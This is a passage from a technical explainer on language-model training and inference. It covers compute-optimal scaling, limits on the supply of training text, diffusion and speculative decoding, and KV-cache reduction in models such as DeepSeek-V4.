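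To find the best split, substitute $D=C/(6N)$ and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. At the optimum,

$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}}=\frac{bB}{D^{b}},\qquad N\propto C^{\,b/(a+b)},\qquad D\propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

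The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published did not fit their own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* and obtained

$$L\approx1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For a budget of $10^{24}$ FLOPs, this version gives about 18 tokens per weight, close to the usual rule of thumb of 20. With the rule, the calculation is short:

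$$C=6N\times20N=120N^2$$
$$N=\sqrt{10^{24}/120}\approx91\text{ billion},\qquad D=20N\approx1.8\text{ trillion}$$

A developer who started from GPT-3 and used the 2020 advice to scale up to the same budget would train about 406 billion weights on 410 billion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.98 for that model and 1.96 for the balanced one. A balanced run could reach 1.98 with about half the compute.

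Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the correction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about the same compute to train 280 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error in the 2020 advice to the use of small models, the omission of embedding weights, and a warm-up phase that was the same length even for short runs. They estimate that by 2023 the corrected balance between model size and data was equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much compute, assuming developers followed the old advice and then switched to the new. The gain grows with the compute budget because the two recommendations increasingly differ.

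The formula isn't specific to attention, though its constants depend on the model and the data. Beck and colleagues found similar compute-optimal token counts for transformers and xLSTM, a recurrent architecture, so a large recurrent model also needs trillions of tokens.

### Training past the compute-optimal point

The rule of 20 tokens gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores what the model costs to use. Each token that a model reads or writes takes about $2N$ FLOPs, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. Developers can make up for the missing weights by training on more text. The refitted formula gives these ways to reach the loss of the 91-billion-weight model:

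| Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | $1.0\times10^{24}$ |
| 46 billion | 4.8 trillion | 105 | $1.3\times10^{24}$ |
| 23 billion | 39 trillion | 1,700 | $5.4\times10^{24}$ |
| 11 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

Halving the model adds 31 per cent to the training compute and halves the compute per token in use. The savings outweigh the extra training compute once the model has processed about 3.4 trillion tokens for users, which would take 34 days for a service that handles 100 billion tokens a day. The next halving adds much more training compute, and after that the penalty for the model's size alone exceeds the target, so no amount of data would be enough. The last rows extend the formula far beyond the experiments behind it, so the direction they show is more reliable than the exact amounts.

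Reinforcement learning is another reason to prefer smaller models, because a model generates large amounts of text during that stage. The compute needed to run a model also matters more when it writes long chains of reasoning before answering.

Current models go far beyond 20 tokens per weight, though for mixture-of-experts models the ratio depends on which weights one counts:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per active weight | Tokens per weight in total |
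|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 670 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 2,800 | 82 |

The last row uses the 16 billion weights active during generation and a total of 552 billion, which excludes a separate lookup memory. By the rule of 20, a conventional model with the same training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have about 284 billion weights and be trained on about 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used about a sixth as many active weights and almost six times as many tokens. Counting all the weights gives 21 tokens per weight, which is close to the rule. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models that use every weight for every token, so it doesn't establish whether to count active or total weights.

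The 45 trillion training tokens of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash include images. DeepSeek (2026) reports a seven-to-one ratio of text-only to multimodal data, or about 39 trillion text-only tokens. The company reports that the base model matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with about a third of the weights. It credits better training data as well as the new design, so the result doesn't measure the effect of longer training alone.

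### How much text exists

The supply of suitable text limits how many tokens a developer can add. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes low-quality text and allows for training on good text several times. They expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained far past the compute-optimal ratio.

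By this estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens are 11 per cent of the stock of usable public text. If all of GPT-6 Astra's estimated $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOPs went into pretraining, the rule of 20 would give about 56 trillion tokens, or a fifth of the stock. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 670 tokens per active weight, the same compute would use 324 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of the stock. OpenAI has not published the number of tokens it used to train GPT-6 Astra.

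Selecting for quality reduces the supply of training data further. DeepSeek removes web pages that programs generated in bulk from templates, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes favoring scientific papers, technical reports and other long documents. Good documents of this kind are much scarcer than web text in general.

### Repeating the same text

One way to stretch the supply is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to measure the effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. With up to four passes over the data, the loss was almost as low as with the same amount of fresh text. Further passes were worth less and less. They describe the decline with an effective number of tokens. For $U$ unique tokens and $k$ passes,

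$$D_{\text{eff}}=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-(k-1)/R^*}\right)\right],\qquad R^*\approx15.4$$

| Passes over the text | Worth as many fresh passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| unlimited | 16.4 |

Repeating training text can therefore replace a moderate amount of new text, but beyond about 16 passes most of the extra compute is wasted. The formula describes ordinary next-token training, and the limit depends on the training method.

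Large training runs repeat some of their data. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek assigns different numbers of passes to different sources. A figure such as 45 trillion tokens therefore includes repeated text, so the amount of distinct text the model processed is smaller.

### Text written by models

Another option is to have existing models write more text. Plain output from a weaker model adds little, since it mostly rewords what is already in the training data. DeepSeek calls such material "implicit duplication" and filters out much of it, along with poor machine translations, because it may harm the model over a long training run. When each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, rare words and facts gradually disappear, which is called model collapse. Keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this.

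Rewriting good sources can still help. For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot compared three ways of training on the same encyclopedia text, testing each on short factual questions. Ten passes over the original gave 23.8 per cent accuracy, ten passes over one rewritten version gave 27.4, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9. The rewrites contained no new facts, but varied wording made the facts easier to learn. However, the rewriting model had been trained on far more text than this encyclopedia, so the experiment does not show that a model can create useful data from nothing.

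### Fixed data and ample compute

If compute keeps growing faster than the supply of text, developers will need methods that help models learn more from each document. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with the data fixed at 200 million tokens. Adding weights and passes over the data eventually worsened predictions on new text, because the models began to memorise the training data. Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, prevented this, and the best setting was 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. They estimate that the combined method needs about a fifth of the data that standard training needs to reach the same loss.

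A second model can also supply a richer training signal without new text. In *BabyHGRN*, Haller and colleagues trained one model on 10 million words, then used its full next-token probabilities to help train another of the same size on the same words. Accuracy on BLiMP rose from 69.4 to 72.1 per cent.

Diffusion language models change the prediction task. In the most common kind, the training program hides a random share of the tokens and the model predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills in several in each round. Each training pass over a document hides different tokens, so the same text provides many different prediction tasks, whereas a next-token model repeats the same task on every pass.

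Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared autoregressive and diffusion models in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. The autoregressive models had the lower loss when compute was low, but the diffusion models reached a lower loss after enough passes over the same text. Repeated text stayed almost as useful as fresh text for about 100 passes with the diffusion models, compared with about four with the autoregressive models. When fresh text is plentiful, diffusion models lose this advantage and need more compute to reach the same loss.

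The comparison may understate what autoregressive models can do. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding input tokens. Similar gains came from stronger weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The BabyLM scores also fit this view. Simple Diffusion beat the plain GPT-2 baseline by three points, but most versions of GPT-BERT, which combines hidden-word and next-token training, scored higher still.

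### The comparison with a child

Children learn to speak from far less language than any of these models use. Yang and colleagues collect estimates that children hear between 6 and 60 million words by age five. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning* puts the total at roughly 100 million by age twelve. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first competition, reports that language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more data than children. That gap has widened, since 33 trillion tokens, at about three-quarters of a word per token, are about 25 trillion words, some 250,000 times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

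Most of that text is unrelated to learning to speak, and it includes programming, mathematics, science and many languages. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models trained on 100 million words came close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model on BLiMP but fell well short of it on tests of language understanding. The small models also could not reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Earlier work suggests that this ability appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

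Counting words also leaves out much of what a child learns from. A child can see and touch what people talk about, and gets replies. Blind children learn language too, so sight is not essential. Word counts can also miss repetition in a model's training, since BabyLM models may train on each text ten times.

Researchers can use small models to test whether a rule is learnable from a given amount of text. In the study by Yang and colleagues, transformers trained on 10 million words did better than chance on all four constructions, even without direct examples of the rules. This weakens the argument that children must be born with those rules, but it does not show that children learn them in the same way. The tests for children and models also differ too much to compare scores directly.

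The models still learn much more slowly than children in at least one respect. Children correctly form questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" from about age four and a half. After training on 100 million words, the transformers got 52 per cent of such questions right, no better than guessing. The LSTMs got 45 per cent, so attention alone cannot explain the gap between the models and children.

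## Generating tokens one at a time

A transformer trains on all positions at once but generates one token at a time, because each token the program draws changes the probabilities of later tokens. After "The keys were", a model might give "still" a probability of 0.5, "lost" 0.3 and "here" 0.2. If the program draws "still", the next word could well be "missing". If it draws "lost", the next word is more likely to be "for" or "in". A model that trains on 4,096 tokens in one pass therefore needs about 4,096 passes to write that many.

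### Prefill and decode

The user's prompt is known in advance, so the model can still process all its tokens in parallel. This first phase, called prefill, is a single masked forward pass, as in training, except that the program saves the keys and values from every layer. The program then draws the first new token from the probabilities at the last position.

The second phase, decode, repeats the following steps:

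1. The program feeds the newest token into the model.
2. In each layer, the model computes a query, key and value for that token, and the program adds the key and value to the saved ones.
3. The layer compares the query with every saved key and takes a weighted average of the saved values.
4. The feed-forward network processes the result and passes it to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the program draws a new token from the probabilities.
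6. If the token marks the end of the text, or the text has reached its length limit, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to the first step.

As *Framing LLM Inference* explains, prefill multiplies matrices by matrices, while a decode step for one user multiplies matrices by a single vector. This difference accounts for most of the cost of generation.

### The KV cache

The saved keys and values form the KV cache. The program can reuse them because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors at earlier positions. Without the mask, each new token would change all of those vectors, and the program would have to recompute them. Old queries are not needed again, because each one is used only to compute the output at its own position.

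Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens from a start marker. Without a cache, it processes one token at the first step, two at the second and 1,000 at the last:

$$1+2+\dots+1{,}000=\frac{1{,}000\times1{,}001}{2}=500{,}500$$

With a cache, the model processes 1,000 tokens in all. It still compares each new token with the earlier ones, so the last step needs 1,000 dot products per head.

The cache takes up memory in return. For each token it needs

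$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{key-value heads}\times\text{head width}\times\text{bytes per number}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Meta's Llama 65B (2023) has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 components, and every head has its own keys and values. In a 16-bit format, each token takes $2\times80\times64\times128\times2$ bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes. The model's full context of 2,048 tokens takes 5.4 gigabytes. A context of 100,000 tokens would take 262 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights.

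Models with fewer key-value heads need less cache memory per token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), a blog post, calculates about 130 kilobytes per token for Mistral 7B, which has eight key-value heads in each of its 32 layers. Cohere's Command-R has 64 in each of its 40 layers and needs 1.3 megabytes per token.

A recurrent network has no such cache. An LSTM with 80 layers and 8,192 components in each of its two lists would have a state of 2.6 megabytes, exactly as much as Llama 65B stores for a single token. The LSTM's state would still be that size after a million tokens, and each step would take the same time as the first. But the fixed size limits how much of the text the LSTM can remember, while the transformer keeps a separate entry for every token.

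### Why decoding waits on memory

A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights takes up 60 gigabytes. At each decode step for one user, the chip has to read all the weights to process a single token, as in a recurrent step. It performs 60 billion FLOPs for the 60 billion bytes it reads, or one FLOP per byte. In the time it takes to read a byte, a Rubin can perform 208 FLOPs and an H100 about 295.

NVIDIA lists the H100's bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip's listed speed of 1,979 trillion FLOPs per second applies only to matrices with a suitable pattern of zeros, so the table uses half that figure. The Rubin column uses NVIDIA's figures for ordinary matrices.

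| Task for a 30-billion-weight model | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights once | 18 ms | 3.1 ms |
| Do the arithmetic for one token | 0.06 ms | 0.015 ms |
| Process a prompt of 1,000 tokens | 61 ms | 15 ms |
| Generate 1,000 tokens for one user | 18 s | 3.1 s |

The newer chip is almost six times as fast at decoding, but its arithmetic units would still be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. In prefill, each weight is read once and used for all 1,000 prompt tokens, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Processing a prompt token therefore takes less than a two-hundredth of the time needed to generate a new token. These figures leave out the cache, which adds to the data read at every step.

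They are also lower bounds. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single-user decoding with models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four NVIDIA GPUs. The small L4 reached about 81 per cent of its maximum bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27 per cent. Although the H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth, by these figures it decodes less than four times as fast. Better software can help. *LLM inference speed of light* describes a purpose-built program that reached about 90 per cent of the limit with Mistral 7B, though on an RTX 4090, which has less than a third of the H100's bandwidth.

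When a model is too large for one chip, sending messages between chips also slows decoding. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that the delay of these links matters more than the amount of data they can carry. It recommends that hardware research focus on memory and these delays rather than on faster arithmetic.

### What batching can share

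A service with many users can batch their requests, reading the weights once and applying them to every user's newest token. But each user has a different conversation and therefore a different cache, so the chip still has to read every cache in full.

Command-R shows the effect. Its weights take up 70 gigabytes, and a conversation of 4,096 tokens has a cache of 5.4 gigabytes. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, one Rubin would perform as follows:

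| Users | Weights read per generated token | Cache read per generated token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 GB | 5.4 GB | 255 | 255 |
| 8 | 8.8 GB | 5.4 GB | 170 | 1,360 |
| 32 | 2.2 GB | 5.4 GB | 79 | 2,540 |

With 32 users, the chip produces ten times as many tokens per second as with one, but each user gets them at less than a third of the speed. The operator has to choose between low cost and quick replies. At about 40 users, the weights and caches fill the chip's 288 gigabytes of memory. Even with unlimited memory, reading the caches would limit total output to about 3,600 tokens per second.

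Longer conversations make this worse. At 100,000 tokens, one user's cache would take up 131 gigabytes, nearly twice as much as the weights. *How To Scale Your Model* finds that loading the cache takes longer than loading the weights once batches are large. But when several users' conversations share text, such as long instructions at the start, the chip can read that part of the cache once for all of them.

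### Speculative decoding

When the arithmetic units are mostly idle, checking several tokens takes little more time than computing one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small, fast draft model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gives a rule for accepting the predicted tokens so that the output has the same probabilities as sampling from the large model alone.

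Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the draft model gives to token $x$, and $p(x)$ the probability that the large model gives to it in the same place. Each round goes as follows:

1. The draft model writes $\gamma$ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes them all together and computes $p$ at every position.
3. From left to right, the program accepts each guess with probability $\min(1,\,p(x)/q(x))$.
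4. At the first rejection, it discards that guess and all later ones. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))$.
5. If it accepts every guess, it draws one more token from the large model's probabilities.

Each round therefore produces between 1 and $\gamma+1$ tokens. The table follows the first guess after "The keys were", for a draft model that is too fond of "still":

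| Next word | Large model, $p$ | Draft model, $q$ | Guessed and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| still | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| lost | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| here | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The draft model guesses "still" in 70 per cent of rounds, and the program accepts five-sevenths of those guesses, which make up 50 per cent of all rounds. In the other 20 per cent, it rejects "still" and replaces it with "lost" or "here", which the draft model guessed too rarely. Each word's overall frequency then matches $p$.

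The same holds for any two distributions. The program guesses and accepts $x$ with probability $q(x)\times\min(1,p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x),q(x))$. It rejects a guess with probability $1-\sum\min(p,q)$. Since $p$ adds up to one, this equals $\sum\max(0,p-q)$, the total that the replacement step divides by. The two cancel, so the overall probability of $x$ is

$$\min(p(x),q(x))+\max(0,\,p(x)-q(x))=p(x)$$

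A poor draft model therefore makes generation slower but does not change the quality of the text. The guarantee covers the probabilities of the output, so a particular run can still produce different words than it would have without the draft model.

If the program accepts each guess with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, a round produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

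tokens. With $\alpha=0.8$ and five guesses, that is 3.7 tokens. The large model does about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as usual, because the work on rejected guesses is wasted. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights. They calculate that even a simple table of word pairs, used as the draft model, would make translation 1.25 times as fast.

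More recent draft models predict all the positions at once, which avoids a delay for each prediction. But the predictions can be inconsistent with each other. If "of course" and "no problem" are both likely replies, such a model may produce "of problem". *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a small component that adjusts each prediction to the one before it. With seven-token drafts for the model Qwen3-4B, each round produced an average of 5.6 tokens in mathematics, 5.1 in programming and 3.5 in open-ended chat.

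In a busy service, batching already keeps the arithmetic units busy, so every rejected guess takes capacity from other users. Longer drafts of fixed length lowered total output under heavy load, so DeepSeek had drafted only one token at a time for its V4 models. DSpark estimates how likely each guess is to be accepted and adjusts the number it checks to the current load. Under live traffic, V4-Flash users received tokens 60 to 85 per cent faster at the same total output, and V4-Pro users 57 to 78 per cent faster. These gains are measured against one-token drafts, so they understate the gain over decoding without drafts.

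### Generating a block with diffusion

Speculative decoding has to reproduce the probabilities of a model that generates tokens from left to right. Diffusion language models don't have this requirement and work on many positions at once. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion weights, of which 3.8 billion are active. The conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

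The model generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, one after another, and each block starts as random tokens. In each pass, the model predicts all 256 positions together. Attention runs in both directions within the block, and every position can also use the KV cache of the text before the block. The program updates the block after each pass, and about 12 passes are enough on average. The model then processes the finished block once more with a causal mask to add its keys and values to the cache.

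A pass over 256 tokens takes about three times as long as an ordinary decode step. One reason is that the tokens need different experts: in each layer, a block uses about 84 of the 128 on average, while a single token uses eight. But each pass yields about 20 finished tokens. The table gives scores, in per cent, with reasoning switched on, and speeds for one user on an H100:

| Measure | Gemma 4 with speculative decoding | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in blocks |
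|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

Writing in blocks is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with speculative decoding, but clearly less accurate. The middle column shows that most of the drop in competition mathematics appears only when the model writes in blocks, while most of the drop in programming comes from the conversion. The model also reasons more briefly in block mode, which may explain part of the difference.

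Within one pass, the program chooses the token at each position independently, so neighbouring tokens can conflict. In rare cases, DiffusionGemma gets stuck repeating a word such as "the". Diffusion does not necessarily lower scores, though. Mercury 2, a closed diffusion model of unknown size from Inception Labs, scored 91.7 on the same mathematics test, at about 600 tokens per second.

Diffusion's speed advantage depends on idle arithmetic units, as it does in speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma does far more arithmetic per finished token than Gemma 4, and above about 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 with speculative decoding produced more tokens in total. Google DeepMind had not yet optimised its program for large batches, so that threshold could change. For now, diffusion is better suited to giving a single user a fast reply than to serving many users at once.

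NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes models that can each generate text one token at a time, by diffusion, or by drafting tokens and then checking them. The paper estimates that diffusion with an ideal choice of which tokens to keep could produce 76.5 per cent more correct tokens per pass than the drafting mode, but current methods of choosing fall well short of that.

### Reasoning traces and agent sessions

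Generated tokens take longer to process than prompt tokens, and many models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Across seven tests in the DiffusionGemma report, Gemma 4 wrote 7,207 tokens per question with reasoning and 1,816 without. At 303 tokens per second, generation takes about 24 seconds with reasoning instead of six. With reasoning, the model's score in competition mathematics rose from 80.0 to 88.3. Every reasoning token also lengthens the cache that later steps have to read.

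Agents add a different cost. An agent is a model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. After each call, the result joins the conversation and the model continues from there. Suppose a session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and the model makes 50 requests. In each one it writes 500 tokens, and each tool result adds 1,500. If the service discards the cache after every request, the model has to process the whole conversation again each time:

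| Tokens in the session | Cache discarded | Cache kept |
|---|---|---|
| Processed in prefill | 2,950,000 | 83,500 |
| Generated | 25,000 | 25,000 |

Without stored caches, the model processes 118 prompt tokens for each token it generates. Each prompt token costs little, but at that ratio processing the prompt (prefill) can account for a large share of the total cost. Storing the caches reduces the number of prompt tokens processed by a factor of 35.

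This method, called prefix caching, also works across users whose prompts begin with the same instructions. The program can reuse only the part of the stored request before the first token that differs, because the change affects the vectors at every later position. A developer therefore loses almost all the benefit by putting the current time at the top of a prompt instead of at the end.

DeepSeek reports that agents have made its workloads increasingly heavy on input, and it designed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for such workloads. The model has 40 layers. The upper 20 compute their keys and values for the full context from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper half of the model. Prefill uses 8 billion weights per token, half as many as decoding. This reduces the compute needed to process prompts that are new or whose cache is no longer available.

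Caches kept between requests also take up space, and GPU memory is too scarce to hold them all. DeepSeek keeps them in the host computer's main memory or on solid-state drives, so loading time matters. For a model like Llama 65B, the cache for a 10,000-token prefix takes up 26 gigabytes and would take 2.6 seconds to load from a drive that delivers 10 gigabytes per second. A Rubin at 42 per cent of its full speed could reprocess the prefix in about 0.9 seconds, although it could not use that capacity to serve other users. With eight key-value heads per layer instead of 64, the cache would load in about 0.3 seconds, so storing it would save time as well as arithmetic.

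## Reducing the cost of a long context

Llama 65B stores 2.6 megabytes per token in its KV cache, so a conversation of a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes. For the same conversation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890 megabytes for the part of its cache that grows with the text. An entry is what one layer stores for one position. The bytes per token are the product of four factors: the entries per token, the number of layers that store them, the numbers per entry and the bytes per number. Developers have reduced all four. The table uses figures from three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), converted to decimal units.

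| Model | Year | Main change | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 2023 | every head stores its own keys and values | 2.6 MB |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | groups of heads share keys and values | 328 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | one short vector replaces keys and values | 70 KB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 8-bit numbers, plus an index | 48 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | fewer entries than tokens | 3.5 KB |
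| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | layers share caches, 4-bit numbers | 0.89 KB |

The models also differ in size and depth, so the listed change does not explain the whole of each step.

### Fewer numbers per entry

In Llama 65B, the key-value cache entry for one token in one layer holds 64 keys and 64 values of 128 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers. Llama 2 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which eight groups of eight query heads each share one key and one value, reducing the entry to 2,048 numbers. Each query head still computes its own weights over the text, but the features that the eight heads in a group match on must all fit in the same 128-number key. The attention arithmetic stays the same because every query head still compares its query with a key for every token in the context.

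DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention goes further. For each token, the layer computes one short vector $c_j$ of 512 numbers and stores only that. Each head has a matrix $U^K$ that can expand it into a key, $k_j=c_jU^K$, and another that can expand it into a value. In decoding, the program can skip the expansion, because

$$q\cdot(c_jU^K)=(q\,U^{K\top})\cdot c_j$$

DeepSeek-V3 multiplies the new query once by the matrix that expands stored vectors into keys, then compares the result directly with the stored vectors. It then averages the stored vectors and expands only the average. Rotary encoding would break this shortcut because it inserts a position-dependent rotation between the query and the matrix. The model therefore stores another 64 numbers per token to carry the position, for a total of 576. Separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per token.

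Latent attention has drawbacks: all the heads must draw their keys and values from the same 512 numbers, and each dot product in decoding is longer. The extra arithmetic adds little time when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. Latent attention does not reduce the number of comparisons, so the work of processing a prompt still grows quadratically with its length.

### Fewer bytes per number

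Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. The 4-bit format that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. The program divides a small group of numbers by a shared scale and rounds each result to the nearest of these values. With a scale of 0.5, the program reads back 3.0, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.1 as 3.0, 1.0, 0.75 and 0. One large number requires a large scale for its whole group, so the small numbers in that group lose the most precision.

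DeepSeek uses one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers. An entry of 512 numbers then takes 288 bytes, compared with 1,024 in a 16-bit format. The program converts the numbers back before it computes attention, so this step saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic. DeepSeek applied the rounding during post-training so that the weights could adapt to it, and found only a marginal loss. It kept the entries for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because the rounding harmed them more.

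### Sliding windows in most layers

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens and discards older entries. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 60 layers that use a window of 128 tokens and 10 that attend to the whole context. At a million tokens, full attention in all 70 layers would store 70 million entries. MiMo stores 10 million in its full layers and 7,680 in its window layers, about a seventh as many, and its attention arithmetic falls by about the same factor. The reduction is smaller for shorter contexts, about fourfold at 1,000 tokens.

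A window layer cannot read a token 200 positions back, though some of that token's information can arrive indirectly. Each layer can carry information up to 127 positions further, so 60 window layers could in principle cover about 7,600 tokens, but the useful range is much shorter, according to work that DeepSeek cites. The model depends on the ten full layers to retrieve distant details. Those layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the design cuts the quadratic computation to a seventh, but that computation still grows with the square of the context length.

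The memory saving also depends on the serving software. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes an early version of the SGLang serving program that kept the full cache even for the window layers, so the model did less arithmetic but needed as much memory as before. Xiaomi rebuilt the system with separate memory pools for the two kinds of layer, which raised its cache capacity about sevenfold.

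### Merging and selecting tokens in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 reduces the number of entries in layers that still cover the whole context. It alternates two kinds of layer. In compressed sparse attention, a layer does the following:

1. It computes entries of 512 numbers, which all heads use as both keys and values.
2. It merges the entries so that one remains for every four tokens.
3. A small scoring network, the indexer, scores every merged entry against the current token.
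4. The layer reads only the highest-scoring entries, 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.
5. It also reads the last 128 tokens without any merging.

The merge is a weighted average with separate weights for each component. In a group containing "The keys were still", a component that records a plural subject could come almost entirely from "keys". Neighbouring groups overlap, so each merged entry draws on eight tokens. Once those tokens leave the window, the model can no longer retrieve them separately, and any detail lost in the average is gone from that layer.

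The indexer works with shorter vectors. For token $t$ and merged entry $s$, its score is

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\;q^I_{t,h}\cdot k^I_s)$$

Here $q^I_{t,h}$ are 64 small queries of 128 numbers each, $k^I_s$ is one small key per merged entry, and the weights $w_{t,h}$ depend on the current token. The calculation runs on 4-bit numbers. If the calculation gives a relevant entry a low score, the layer never reads that entry.

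Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, so it needs no indexer. It covers the whole text, but only coarsely. Both kinds of layer need the window of recent tokens, because a merged entry is available only after its group is complete.

| Layer, at one million tokens | Entries stored | Entries read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
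| Compressed sparse attention, V4-Pro | 250,000 + window | 1,024 + window |
| Heavily compressed attention | 7,813 + window | 7,813 + window |
| Sliding window only | 128 | 128 |

At this length, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the FLOPs per token and 10 per cent of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active weights. V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the FLOPs and 7 per cent of the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* converts operations into 8-bit equivalents, so part of the reduction in FLOPs comes from lower-precision number formats. Total computation still grows quadratically with prompt length, because for each token, each indexer scores one entry for every four tokens of context.

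### Sharing caches between layers in V4.1-Flash

Only four of the 40 layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash store entries for the whole context. The others reuse these entries with their own queries. Many also reuse an earlier layer's selection of entries, so they don't need to run an indexer.

| Layers | Number | Entries stored for the full context | How they select 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window only | 2 | none | – |
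| Lower half, full | 3 | one per two tokens | own indexer |
| Lower half, reuse | 15 | none | same selection as the full layer before them |
| Upper half, full | 1 | one per token | own indexer |
| Upper half, reindex | 4 | none | own indexer, from a shortlist |
| Upper half, reuse | 15 | none | same selection as the last indexer |

This layout gives the published size of 890 bytes per token. Three layers store half an entry per token and one stores a whole entry, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes up 288 bytes, plus 68 bytes for its indexer key, and 2.5 × 356 = 890. Sharing saved so much space that DeepSeek could merge fewer tokens than in V4, with two per entry in the lower half and no merging in the upper half.

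The reusing layers lack keys and values suited to their own part of the computation. Sharing selections is even riskier, because an entry that one layer leaves out may matter to a later one. The four reindex layers therefore make new selections from a shortlist. The upper half's full layer scores every position and selects up to 2,048 blocks of eight, so the reindex layers score at most 16,384 positions.

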